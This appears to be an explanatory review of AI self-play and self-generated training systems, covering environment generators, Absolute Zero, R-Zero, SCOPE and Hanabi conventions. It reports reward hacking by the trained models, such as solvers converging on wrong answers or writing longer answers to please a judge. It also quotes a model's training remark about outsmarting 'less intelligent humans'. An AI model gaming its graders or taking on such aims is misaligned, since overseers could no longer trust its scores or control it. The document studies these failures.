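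The generator also got better at setting problems. Early in training, 25% of its physics environments printed the formula needed to solve them, but by the end only 5% did.

SPADE depends heavily on human writing for its variety. Before writing an environment, the model receives a passage from a collection of 15,000 mathematical and scientific documents. Without these passages, it once produced the same rotating maze 41 times in a row. Language models that set themselves reasoning problems without outside material have similar trouble.

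### Games from a description, worlds from a video model

*PlayTrain* (Truong, Ying and colleagues, 2026) leaves the choice of game to people and speeds up the rest. A language model turns a short description into a JavaScript game that people can play in a browser and AI agents can train on. A script checks that the game runs and that the same actions always produce the same images.

PlayTrain reproduced 24 existing games, including 8 from Atari. On one machine with four graphics processors, agents trained at an average of 1.07 million steps per second, several times as fast as on the Atari originals. The system can also alter a game on request, for example by adding two more balls to Breakout or sending Flappy Bird through a hoop.

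Twenty people each played eight of the games for 100 seconds per game. Trained agents matched the human average on six, though one of these took 81 million steps. The games are two-dimensional and only a few hundred lines long, so the system can't yet build anything like a modern console game. But it would let an automatic generator try out many worlds with little compute.

A neural network can generate a world frame by frame, without code, as Clune proposed. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 does this, producing realistic scenes that respond to a keyboard and mouse. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) put an agent of the same name into these scenes. The agent is built on the language model Gemini and had learned to act from recordings of people playing video games. In its self-improvement loop, one Gemini model can set tasks, SIMA 2 attempts them, and another Gemini model scores each attempt from video on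 a scale of 0 to 100. SIMA 2 then trains on its scored attempts.

After practising in city scenes, SIMA 2 improved on nearly all of its practice tasks, often by 25 points or more. It also improved on most tasks, such as walking to a red mushroom, in natural scenes where it hadn't practised. The SIMA Team calls this a first, preliminary example of learning inside a universal world model. But most of the tasks involved finding things, and the researchers chose the scenes, so the experiment gives little evidence of what a system would do if it picked its own worlds.

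The Gemini model that supplied the training rewards also scored the results, so part of the improvement could come from learning to score well with that model. An earlier test in the Viking game ASKA gives some independent evidence. SIMA 2 had not previously trained on the game. After practising on tasks set by Gemini, it got much further when following human instructions, building a shelter within an hour.

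### GREMLIN's random games

All the systems that write code rely on language models, which learn from human writing. GREMLIN (November 2026) makes its games without a language model. Gaspard, an independent researcher, took DiscoRL's method for discovering a learning rule and replaced its human-designed games with sixteen made of random neural networks. Gaspard wanted to know whether a rule discovered in these games would also work in games designed by people.

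A GREMLIN game has no pieces, map or story. Its state is a list of 32 numbers between −1 and 1. The learner has four actions and plays for exactly 128 steps. At each step, a network with random settings takes in the state, the action and sometimes a little noise, and puts out a new list, *u*. The game then moves part of the way towards it:

next state = (1 − α) × current state + α × *u*

The number α, fixed for each game, lies between 1/16 and 1. A small α makes the world change slowly.

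Two more random networks determine the reward. One of them, the *anchor*, names a preferred action for every state. The other, *f*, gives the next state a score between −1 and 1. At each step the learner receives

r = −½ · [1 if the action differs from the anchor's, otherwise 0] + ½ · f(next state)

If the learner takes the anchor's action and the next state scores 0.2, the reward is 0.1. If it takes a different action and reaches a state that scores 0.8, the reward is −0.5 + 0.4 = −0.1. Choosing a different action increases the immediate reward only if it raises the next state's score by more than 1, but it can also increase later rewards by leading to better states.

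Many random games would be useless for training, because pressing the same button throughout would do as well as anything. Gaspard therefore screened them:

1. Reject an anchor that prefers the same action in more than 75% of 256 starting states, and try another, up to 32 times.
2. Train Double DQN, a variant of the standard learning algorithm DQN, on the game twice.
3. Keep the game only if both trained learners reliably beat the best single action and the best repeating sequence of actions.
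4. From the first 48 games to pass, choose the eight with the largest advantage over those simple strategies, four in which both learners also beat the anchor, and four at random.

The learning rule then trained on these sixteen games for 224.8 million steps. Disco57, the DiscoRL rule learned from Atari games alone, needed about 34 billion steps, roughly 150 times as many.

Gaspard tested the finished rule by using it to train new agents in 26 games: the 16 from training, four random games that had passed the screening but weren't used in training, and six designed by people. It did better than the untrained rule in all 26. This was an easy test, because the untrained rule did no better in the random games than pressing buttons at random. DQN, which people designed, is a harder comparison. In the four new random games, GREMLIN's improvement over random play was on average 96% as large as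 DQN's, and it beat DQN in one of them.

The games designed by people were much harder for it. Higher scores are better, and each figure is the average of five agents.

| Game | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
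| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

GREMLIN scored below DQN in all six. These scores are averages, and individual agents differed widely. In Space Invaders, three of GREMLIN's five agents scored between 271 and 284, close to DQN, while the other two scored 19 and 34. Disco103 may have been at a disadvantage, because its designers developed it with larger networks that learned from screen images, and here it trained small networks on short lists of numbers.

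The random games may have been too unlike the human ones. They give a reward at every step, and the learner can tell at once from the anchor's half of it whether it chose "correctly". In Acrobot, one of the human games, a learner has to swing back and forth to build momentum before it can reach the goal, and it loses points until it does. GREMLIN's agents had almost never reached the goal after 500,000 steps, but four of the five had learned to by 4 million, so the rule can work when success is delayed, though slowly.

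GREMLIN is good evidence that a learning rule can pick up something useful for human games without training on any, but weak evidence about how far the approach can go. Gaspard completed only one discovery run, on a small budget, so a second might turn out better or worse. The experiment also didn't include a rule trained for equally long on simple human-made tasks, which might have done just as well.

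### What people wrote in each system

The less a system takes from human writing, the narrower its worlds have been so far.

| System | What can vary | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| POET | hills, gaps and stumps | the walker, the physics, the reward, the limits for "too easy" and "too hard" |
| PAIRED | start, goal and walls | the maze format and the reward for reaching the goal |
| OMNI-EPIC | environments and rewards written as code | the writing from which the judge learned what is interesting |
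| DiCode | maps, starting items, goals and some rules | Craftax and its rewards, the first levels, the language model's instructions |
| SPADE | any program the model can write | the documents, a list of six skills to practise, the target success rate |
| PlayTrain | small two-dimensional games | the idea for each game |
| SIMA 2 | generated scenes and tasks | recordings of human play, the choice of scenes, a scoring guide matched to human preferences |
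| GREMLIN | the settings of random networks | the size of the networks, the reward formula, the screening test |

GREMLIN used no examples or descriptions from people, but Gaspard decided that every game would have four actions, last 128 steps and reward agreement with an anchor. The screening also relied on a human judgement that a game is worth keeping if Double DQN can learn it quickly, so it would reject a game that only some unknown kind of learner could master.

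SPADE could in principle write any of GREMLIN's games, and many others. Its results depended heavily on its list of six skills, which includes spatial reasoning and logical deduction. When Liu and colleagues cut the list to two skills, the average score fell from 58.3 to 53.7, erasing most of SPADE's lead over human-engineered environments.

People also chose the tests for judging whether each system worked. PAIRED's learners had to solve mazes drawn by hand, and DiCode's had to survive in Craftax. SPADE's model took tests that included a high-school mathematics competition, and GREMLIN's rule had to work on Space Invaders.

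## What must stay fixed when an AI sets its own problems?

SPADE writes its own training environments, but it draws on human documents and practises skills that people listed. In *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, Schaul (2024) considers a more extreme case, a *closed system* that receives nothing from outside once it is running. An outside observer assesses how well the agent in the system performs but can't send that assessment back in, so the agent has to learn from a substitute, such as a reward formula or an automatic critic.

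### Three conditions for a closed system

Schaul, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that the agent can master any skill if the system meets three conditions. The feedback must be informative and stay aligned with what the observer wants. The agent's experience must cover everything the observer cares about. The system also needs enough memory and computing power, which Schaul expects to become less of a problem as computers improve.

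Feedback is the hardest condition to meet, because a closed system cannot detect a flaw in its own reward formula.

Schaul's example is an agent that writes mathematics. The system contains a program that checks proofs, a list of statements to prove, and an empty list for smaller results. The agent earns 1 point for each new proof of a statement on the first list. It can also invent smaller statements and reuse them in later proofs. The observer wants to know only whether the agent has proved the Riemann hypothesis, which was an open problem when Schaul wrote. The agent might prove it by slowly accumulating useful results, even though it gets no special reward for that proof.

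As Schaul admits, the example avoids most of the difficulty, because a proof checker gives reliable feedback and most subjects have no equivalent. The usual ways of training language models don't solve this problem. Learning to predict the next word doesn't teach a model what people want from it. Human ratings do, but they have to come from outside the system. A model that imitates human ratings could run inside it, but the agent could learn to exploit that model's mistakes.

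### Many games and a meta-critic

Schaul proposes giving the agent many *language games*. A language game is a set of rules, written as code, for an exchange between one or more players, plus a score for each player at the end. Debates and negotiations can take this form. In a negotiation, for example, two players might exchange messages about how to divide some books and hats, and each player's score would be the value of the items it got.

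A reliable score is easier to write for one narrow game than for everything an agent might say. The system then needs a *meta-critic* to decide which games the agent should play. The meta-critic can let the agent play a game for a while and drop it if it does more harm than good, so it doesn't have to judge individual answers. The agent could also write new games for itself, since the rules are only code.

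This reduces the feedback problem but doesn't remove it, because the meta-critic needs its own standard for a good game. Schaul leaves open whether a measure such as learning progress would suffice once the agent invents the games. He also expects the builders of a real system to keep checking it and to intervene. Schaul ran no experiments, but several groups have since built systems that come close to the closed case.

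### Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had a single language model invent programming problems and solve them. A *code executor*, which simply runs Python programs, checks the results. Each problem involves a program, an input and an output. Suppose the program sorts a list of numbers and removes the smallest, so that the input 5, 2, 9 gives the output 5, 9. The model can practise on this in three ways:

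- **Deduction.** It sees the program and the input, and predicts the output.
- **Abduction.** It sees the program and the output, and looks for an input. Any input that works is correct, so 9, 1, 5 is as good as the original list.
- **Induction.** It sees several inputs with their outputs and a short description, and writes a program. The executor tests this program on further examples that the model hasn't seen.

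Training repeats the following loop:

1. As the *proposer*, the model looks at a few of its earlier problems and writes a different one. For induction, it takes an existing program and writes new inputs and a description.
2. The executor runs the program. It rejects programs that crash, use software packages that could damage the computer, or give different outputs in two runs. Otherwise it records the output as the correct answer.
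3. As the *solver*, the model attempts the problem several times, and the executor checks each answer.
4. Both roles earn rewards, which update the same network.

The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on *s*, the share of attempts that succeed:

proposer's reward = 1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1

The proposer receives a reward of 0.75 for a problem that the solver gets right a quarter of the time, 0.25 for one that it gets right three quarters of the time, and nothing for an impossible one. This formula favours the hardest problems that the solver can sometimes do, whereas DiCode's learnability measure favours problems with a 50% success rate.

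The loop started from one trivial program that returns its input. Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on coding and mathematics problems written by people. The average score of a coding model with 7 billion parameters rose from 40.2 to 50.4. The best earlier model of that size scored 48.6 after training on 57,000 curated problems. Zhao and colleagues' model also improved from 23.9 to 39.1 on mathematics, although it had practised only on code. Larger models gained more. The improvement was 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion.

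"Zero" refers only to the data for this stage of training. The model had already learned from a great deal of human text and code. Most of the benefit evidently came from practising on checked problems rather than from learning to set them. When Zhao and colleagues trained a general 7-billion-parameter model only as a solver, it gained 5.6 points, compared with 7.0 for the full method.

The executor checks answers but not the reasoning that leads to them. During training, one model wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment" and say such systems still need oversight.

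### Replacing the executor with a vote

In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) used no executor, so that a model could set itself mathematics questions in ordinary language. They made two copies of a model, a Challenger that writes questions and a Solver that answers each one ten times. The Solver's most common answer is treated as correct. A question is used for training only if three to seven of the ten answers match that answer, a filter meant to remove questions that are too easy or too hard.

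This worked well at first. Over three rounds, a model with 4 billion parameters improved from 42.6 to more than 49 on a set of mathematics tests. Absolute Zero reached 46.4 from the same starting model, though it practised on code. But in the fourth round, R-Zero's score fell sharply. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, began to decline after one round.

The official answers became less reliable as the questions got harder. Using GPT-4o, a stronger model, as a reference, Huang and colleagues found that the share of correct official answers fell from 79% to 63% in three rounds. But wrong answers can't fully explain why the models got worse. In a separate check using Google's Gemini, the smallest model began to decline when 71% of its official answers were still correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving until only 49% were correct. Huang and colleagues suspect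 that the models also declined because their training data became less varied.

### Seven combinations of gate and reward

The executor in Absolute Zero decides which problems enter training and supplies rewards by checking answers. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) separates these two jobs to find out which one keeps training stable.

With the gate on, a program entered training only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice. With the gate off, any proposal in a readable format could enter. The solver's reward came either from the executor or from agreement among its own answers. The proposer received a higher reward when the solver did badly, measured against either the executor's output or the answer the proposer had claimed was correct.

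The researchers used a 4-billion-parameter model and two tasks, which were predicting the output of Python programs and doing the same for programs in a tiny language made for the study, with 15 operations and two whole-number variables. They tested seven of the eight possible combinations.

| Gate | Proposer's reward relies on | Solver's reward relies on | Python accuracy | Tiny-language accuracy |
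|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Before training* | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| On | executor | executor | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | executor | agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | its own answer | agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | executor | executor | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | its own answer | executor | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | executor | agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | its own answer | agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

On Python, every run with the gate improved and every run without it collapsed. In the most surprising run, the gate was on but neither reward used the executor or depended on the correct answer. The executor did nothing except reject programs that crashed or gave inconsistent outputs, yet the model's accuracy still rose from 0.14 to 0.67.

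When the solver's reward relies on agreement, wrong answers can earn full reward. The solver answers each problem 16 times, and each answer earns the share of the 16 that match it. Suppose a program's output is 7, but the solver answers 7 four times and 9 twelve times. Each correct answer earns 4/16, or 0.25, and each wrong one earns 12/16, or 0.75, so training makes 9 more likely. Once all 16 answers are 9, they all earn 1, and because none scores higher than the others, the reward no longer pushes the solver toward a different answer. In the Python runs without a gate, the gap between this reward and true accuracy came close to its maximum of 1 within about 200 steps, which means the solver earned almost full reward for answers that were almost all wrong.

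The gate probably helps because a clear program has one right answer that attempts can converge on, while wrong answers tend to differ. An ambiguous program doesn't give the solver this advantage.

The solver also collapsed on Python, even though the executor checked its answers correctly. Without a gate, the proposer wrote programs whose output could change between runs, for example because it depended on the order in which Python listed the members of a set. The executor recorded only one of the possible outputs, so even a perfect solver could not have predicted it reliably.

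Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict gate is enough for stability and that no reward they tested is enough without one. But their proposer's reward was 1 minus the solver's success rate, so a problem that nobody could solve got the highest reward. Absolute Zero gives no reward for such problems, and none of the seven combinations used that rule. A better reward for the proposer might have slowed the collapse.

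The tiny language behaved differently because every valid expression in it has exactly one whole number as its output, so the proposer can't write an ambiguous program. The language's design therefore served part of the gate's purpose. When the interpreter judged the answers, the solver stayed close to its starting accuracy even without a gate. It got worse only when its reward relied on agreement. The gains on this task are less certain because the test had only 150 problems, so an increase from 0.53 to 0.60 means about ten more correct answers.

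**A better-informed proposer sped up the solver's collapse.** Two of the Python runs without a gate rewarded the solver for agreement. The solver collapsed faster when the proposer's reward relied on the executor than when it relied on the proposer's own answers. Pu and colleagues attribute this to the cleaner, more structured programs that the better-informed proposer wrote. The solver's answers converge more quickly when programs are written this way, and without a gate they settled on wrong answers. With the gate on, a run with the same pair of rewards reached 0.67.

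The explanation is plausible but uncertain. Pu and colleagues say elsewhere that agreement is easiest on ambiguous problems, which is hard to reconcile with clean programs speeding up the collapse. In the tiny language, the run with the better-informed proposer also ended higher, at 0.38 compared with 0.18.

### How strict does the gate have to be?

Pu and colleagues then let through some of the rejected Python programs, in runs where neither reward relied on the executor. Accuracy was 0.67 with a strict gate and 0.65 when 20% of the rejected programs got in, but it fell to 0.004 at 40%. An average that included other kinds of problem was still slightly above its starting value at that point, so anyone watching only the average would have missed the collapse. A problem was already visible in the training data when 5% of the rejected programs got in, as the gap between the solver's reward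 and its true accuracy rose from 0.16 to 0.44.

Even with a strict gate, the model's progress stalled after about 440 steps. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's new problems entered the training pool, mostly because the proposer had stopped producing problems of the right difficulty. A looser gate didn't help. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding outside problems, but then the system would no longer be closed.

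A gate can't supply broad experience, Schaul's second condition. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) measured the variety in sets of tasks by estimating how many distinct kinds each set contained. The tasks that DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.5 invented without examples scored 12.0 and 11.1, respectively. A collection of 175 ready-made tasks scored 20.0, and a model that drew on the whole collection reached 29.1. Outside examples therefore still add a good deal of variety, as SPADE's human documents did.

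### Tasks with no right answer

An executor can't check an essay or a travel plan. Kwan, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, replaced it with a Judge, which is a frozen copy of the language model that training starts from. Two other copies, a Challenger and a Solver, keep learning:

1. The Challenger reads a Wikipedia article, searches for related material and writes a task that requires research.
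2. The Judge rejects the task if it has nothing to do with the article or doesn't make clear which people, places or things it is about.
3. The Judge uses the article to write a *rubric*, a list of specific points that a good answer should contain.
4. The Solver, which doesn't see the article, searches for information and writes an answer.
5. The Judge marks each point as met or not met. The share of points met is the main part of the Solver's reward.

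The Challenger gets the highest reward when the Solver meets half the points on average. The Judge is no more capable than the original model, but it has the article, so it can check the Solver's answers against facts that the Solver has to find.

Kwan and colleagues compared three rounds of SCOPE with ordinary training on about 9,000 prompts from existing collections. The scores are averages over eight tests of research, planning, advice and creative writing.

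| Starting model | Before training | SCOPE | Existing prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.4 | 34.8 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.7 | 43.1 | 41.5 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 30.7 | 38.5 | 39.0 |

Another AI model, GPT-5.4-mini, scored these tests, so the Solver may partly have learned what AI judges score highly. The models also improved by 8 to 14 points on short factual questions, which is more independent evidence of progress because those questions have known answers.

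SCOPE needed its safeguards. Without the check in step 2, the Challenger drifted towards generic tasks that did not use the article, and Qwen3-8B ended at 37.4. SCOPE also reduces the reward for very long answers. Without that penalty, the Solver wrote increasingly long answers because the Judge tended to rate them higher, and the score fell to 32.8. Both versions ended below the untrained model, although they had seemed to be working for two rounds.

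The quality of the rubric mattered more than the ability to apply it. When a 4-billion-parameter model wrote the rubrics instead of an 8-billion-parameter one, the average score fell by 2.8 points, because the smaller model often left specific facts out of its rubrics, so almost any answer on the topic could pass. Changing the size of the marking model changed the score by only 0.7 points.

Yu and colleagues found a similar benefit from rubrics when they tested nine AI judges on 150 comparisons designed to mislead them through length, formatting or tone. The judges picked the better answer 36–54% of the time without a rubric and 64–84% with one. Even with a rubric, such judges make many mistakes that a Solver could learn to exploit if it trained against them for long enough.

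### Can the gate itself learn?

Later work on R-Zero supports the case for a gate. In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) took 200 of its questions from each of five rounds and had GPT-5.6-Sol, a much stronger model, check them for missing conditions, contradictions and other flaws. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% to 39.5% over the five rounds. R-Zero's filter lowered the share further, to 27.6% of the questions it kept in the fifth round. The filter keeps questions that produce moderate disagreement among the Solver's answers, and a badly written question can cause disagreement just as a hard one can.

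Li and colleagues also tested whether the flawed questions did any harm. They compared two training sets of 1,273 questions, identical except that GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired 507 invalid questions in one. Training on the repaired set led to an average of 49.9 on mathematics tests, compared with 46.5 for the original. This is better evidence of harm than the decline of R-Zero alone, because the amount of training and most of the questions were the same.

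Their own system, R-Quest, adds checks for flawed and repeated questions. Before self-play begins, the Solver learns from examples labelled by GPT-5.6-Sol to answer "INVALID" when a question has a flaw. During self-play, a majority of nine responses decides whether a question is valid. Repetition had become a serious problem in R-Zero, where three types of question made up 59.5% of a sample from the fifth round. In R-Quest, a frozen copy of the starting model compares each question with eight others and rejects it if any is essentially the same problem. A new question has about a 43% chance of passing if 10% of the other questions are of the same type, and a 6% chance if 30% are.

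After ten rounds, R-Quest scored 5.8 points above the starting model on mathematics, while R-Zero scored 11.6 points below it. R-Quest still takes its official answers from a vote, so its reward is unreliable, but as in the Python experiment, better control over the questions was enough to make the reward usable.

R-Quest also shows that a gate doesn't have to be completely frozen. The Solver that judges validity keeps changing as it trains. Each round mixes in some of the original labelled examples to preserve the Solver's ability to spot flawed questions. These examples stay the same and came from a stronger model outside the loop.

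*J-Zero* (2026) also trains the judge, alongside the Challenger and the Solver, because a fixed judge may limit how far they can improve. The judge learns from pairs of better and worse answers produced during self-play. This could let it keep up with an improving Solver, but it brings back Schaul's problem. If the judge starts to prefer the wrong things, data from the same loop may only confirm the mistake. *G-Zero* (2026), another method for open-ended tasks, still treats robust filtering as essential to avoid collapse.

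### What the AI wrote and what people fixed

| System | What the AI wrote | What controlled the problems | What judged the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | programs, inputs and descriptions | the executor's checks for crashes, unsafe packages and inconsistent outputs | the executor |
| R-Zero | questions and official answers | a required range of agreement, with no check for validity | a vote |
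| R-Quest | questions and official answers | a learned validity check and a frozen model that looked for repeats | a vote |
| SCOPE | tasks and rubrics | a frozen model following written instructions | the same frozen model |

The AI wrote the individual problems in all four systems, and in three of them it also wrote the answers or the marking criteria. People wrote the rules for what counts as a problem, the reward formulas and the limits on difficulty. In the Python experiment, the check that kept training sound was very small. It ran each program twice and rejected it if it crashed or the outputs differed. The check contained no human examples or answers. It worked because it relied on the Python interpreter, which people wrote and the model couldn't change.

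SCOPE's check is less clearly human-made. People wrote the Judge's instructions and the penalty for long answers, but the Judge's standard for a good task comes from a model that learned from human writing. R-Quest's validity check came mainly from another AI, so the fixed reference doesn't have to be a rule that a person wrote, but it does seem to need a source that the learner can't change during training. All of this evidence comes from fairly small models. Larger versions of R-Zero declined later than smaller ones, so a much stronger model might train for longer without a gate before it declines.

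Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) found a similar pattern in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers. Self-improvement has been strongest where a formal checker can verify the results and weakest where a model relies on its own judgment. They treat choosing what is worth checking as a separate problem. The executor doesn't help with that choice, because running a program twice can show that its output is consistent, but not that anyone has a reason to want it.

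## Would discoveries made under machine-designed rules mean anything to people?

A program can master a game that no person plays or would want to play. A good strategy for one of GREMLIN's random games is a discovery about that game, and a system that wrote and solved a million such games would make a million discoveries. People might still get nothing from any of them. They might not understand the strategies, or they might be unable to coordinate with a machine that used them, like a driver who keeps left meeting one who keeps right. They might also understand a strategy but have no use for it.

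### New to whom, and learnable by whom?

Researchers call a system *open-ended* if it never stops producing new and interesting things. Hughes and colleagues define this precisely by adding an observer. The system produces a series of *artefacts*, such as aircraft designs, proofs or strategies. The observer studies the artefacts so far and tries to predict later ones. The system is open-ended for that observer if the series is both novel and learnable.

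Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting artefact number T after studying the first t artefacts, and let E be the average over anything random. The two conditions are:

Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

Learnability: for every T and every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

Novelty means that however much the observer has studied, something harder to predict always lies further ahead. Learnability means that studying more of the series always makes the rest easier to predict. Suppose an engineering student has these average errors for a series of aircraft designs:

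| Designs studied | Error on design 20 | Error on design 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 15 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The error increases along each row and decreases down each column, so the designs meet the requirements for novelty and learnability, respectively. A mouse would find the same designs novel but could never learn from them. An alien with a vast knowledge of aircraft would understand them all but find nothing new.

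A television showing random static is learnable but not novel. A viewer soon learns that every pattern of dots is equally likely, and frame 3,000 is then no harder to predict than frame 2,000. If the television instead keeps switching to a new kind of noise, chosen at random, it is novel but not learnable, because each switch is a surprise and the earlier kinds of noise don't help the viewer predict the next one.

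AlphaGo meets both conditions, novelty and learnability, for people, at least for as long as anyone has watched it. The artefacts are the successive versions of its policy during training. They are novel because they win with moves that professionals would rarely choose. They are learnable because people who study AlphaGo's play win more often against it, although its later versions still beat them.

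Suppose a program produced stronger and stronger policies for one of GREMLIN's games. A person watching would see a button pressed, 32 numbers change, and another button pressed. Each new policy would surprise them, but studying a hundred earlier ones probably wouldn't help them predict the next. A neural network that had studied the same hundred might predict it quite well. The program would then be open-ended for the network, but little better than the jumping television for the person.

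Hughes and colleagues think people find AlphaGo's discoveries novel and learnable "largely because it was humans who invented the game". This is plausible, since a game people have enjoyed for thousands of years, as they have Go, must suit human eyes and memories. But they offer no comparison with a game that people didn't invent, and the quality of the rules may matter more than who wrote them.

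Human memory also limits what people can learn. Hughes and colleagues give the example of someone reading a series of ever more advanced Wikipedia articles, who eventually forgets what a derivative is and can no longer follow the article on the chain rule. An AI with a larger memory could keep learning from such a series long after people had lost track of it.

### Ten levers

Even a simple strategy can be useless to someone who doesn't share it. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) show this in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers, nine worth 1 point and one worth 0.9. If they choose the same lever, they score its value. Otherwise they score nothing.

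In self-play, a program playing both sides soon settles on one of the 1-point levers, perhaps the fourth, and scores 1 every time. A second training run might settle on the seventh, and then a player from the first run and a player from the second will score 0 together. Separate runs settle on the same lever only one time in nine, so players from different runs average about 0.11 points together. They would score 0.9 if both chose the odd lever, but self-play never leads them to it because players trained together can score 1 with any of the others.

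"Always pull the fourth lever" is a *convention*, an arbitrary way of coordinating that works only between those who share it. Self-play causes less trouble in chess and Go, where confusing the opponent is an advantage.

Hu and colleagues' method, Other-Play, prevents arbitrary choices from paying off in training. It looks for the policy

π* = argmax E[ J(π¹, φ(π²)) ]

Here π¹ and π² are the two players' policies, J is their expected joint reward, and φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. In the lever game, φ shuffles the nine equal levers but not the 0.9 lever, because moving that one would change the rewards. If both players always pull the fourth lever, the relabelling means one player's "fourth" could be any of the other's nine, so the pair averages 0.11. If both pull the 0.9 lever, they still score 0.9, so every separate training run settles on that lever.

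### Private signals in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. They try to lay out cards in five colours, each in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. A player can use a hint to point out all of the partner's cards of one colour or one number. Three misplayed cards end the game.

Swapping the colours in Hanabi doesn't change the game, so Hu and colleagues shuffled them randomly and separately for each player during training. They trained 12 programs with each of four methods, then paired programs from different runs.

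| Training method | Score with its own partner | Score with a separately trained partner |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Both additions | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The extra task was to predict whether a card was safe to play or discard, which encouraged programs to rely on what the hints literally revealed. Programs trained by ordinary self-play played almost perfectly with their own partners but very badly with others. In one mismatched pair, a player used a hint about one colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

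Other-Play removes only the conventions that depend on *which* colour a player names. One program trained this way hinted any colour to mean "play your fifth card". This signal works however the colours are shuffled, but a newcomer would not understand it.

Hu and colleagues then recruited 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but weren't experts. Each played one game with the best Other-Play program that had both additions and one with a leading self-play program. People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play program and 9.15 with the self-play one. They lost all three lives in 45% of games with the Other-Play program and 85% with the self-play one. Both programs were tested on the same 20 decks, and the Other-Play program did better on 15, worse on 3 and the same on 2.

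The difference is large for such a small test, but Other-Play may not account for all of it, because the self-play program came from an earlier project. That program averaged 20.99 with copies of itself trained from different random starting settings, so doing well with similar machines was a poor guide to doing well with people. Even the better program scored far less with people than with other programs. Its training also needed human help, because the researchers had to specify that the colours were interchangeable.

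### People have private signals too

Experienced Hanabi players also read more into a hint than it literally reveals. To measure how much, Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, calculated the chance that each card a player put down would fail, given only the literal hints and the visible cards. They compared the average with what happened:

convention gap = predicted failure rate − actual failure rate

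They applied this to 9,017 plays from an online Hanabi community and to five levels of AI agent. The level 1 agents had learned to take hints literally. Each later level took the previous level's play into account during training, so it could infer more from a hint. None of the agents learned from human games.

| Convention gap, in percentage points | Level 5 agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| All plays | 21.7 | 26.2 |
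| Playing a card just after a colour hint about it | 40.3 | 40.9 |
| Playing a card just after a colour hint about a *different* card | 13.7 | 61.3 |

The level 1 agents had an overall gap of only 1.6 points. In the most common situation, people and level 5 agents behaved almost identically. A colour hint in Hanabi doesn't reveal a card's number, so playing the card at once looks reckless. The level 5 agents would have been expected to fail 41.1% of the time but failed only 0.8% of the time, apparently because both partners treated the hint as "play this now". People and machines probably arrived at this rule separately because the game rewards it.

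The bottom row of the table includes what the community calls a *finesse*, in which a player hints about one card to get their partner to play another. When people played a card they had no hints about, straight after a colour hint about a different card, the literal chance of failure was 69.6%, but they failed 5.7% of the time. The agents hardly ever tried such plays.

So people use private signals too. An outsider would find the finesse as baffling as any code that a program invents in self-play. It has spread because the community publishes its conventions and teaches them to newcomers, and people could in principle learn a machine's conventions the same way.

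The comparison is limited because Fukushima and Puphal didn't pair people with the agents, and equal gaps don't prove that the two groups attach the same meaning to a hint. The human players had also studied a shared system, so they aren't typical.

Getting rid of a machine's conventions may be harder than explaining them. When Fukushima and Puphal stopped the level 5 agents from playing a card immediately after a colour hint, the agents often played it a turn later instead. Blocking eight of their main signals one at a time produced losses that added up to 0.77 points, but blocking all eight together lowered the score by 1.84. The signals evidently overlap, so a programmer who removes one baffling habit may find that another has replaced it.

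### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero can't explain its chess in words, but Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, found a way to teach some of it. Their method works as follows:

1. Take a position and compare the line of play that AlphaZero's search prefers with lines it rejects.
2. Look for a pattern in the network's internal numbers that is stronger in the preferred line. In symbols, find a list of weights **v** such that **v** · **z**⁺ ≥ **v** · **z**⁻ at each move, where **z**⁺ and **z**⁻ are the network's internal numbers in the preferred and rejected lines. Keep the weights as small as possible, so that most are zero. This pattern is the candidate "concept".
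3. Find an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chooses the right move in positions where the concept applies. Train it on some of these positions and test it on others, to check that the concept is teachable.
4. Keep the concept only if positions from AlphaZero's own games describe it better than positions from human games do.
5. Turn the remaining concepts into chess puzzles.

Step 3 removed 97.6% of the candidates and step 4 removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving fewer than 2 in 100. People might still be able to learn some of the candidates that were removed. Step 3 required an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final one less than 20% of the time, so it would also reject ideas that AlphaZero had learned early.

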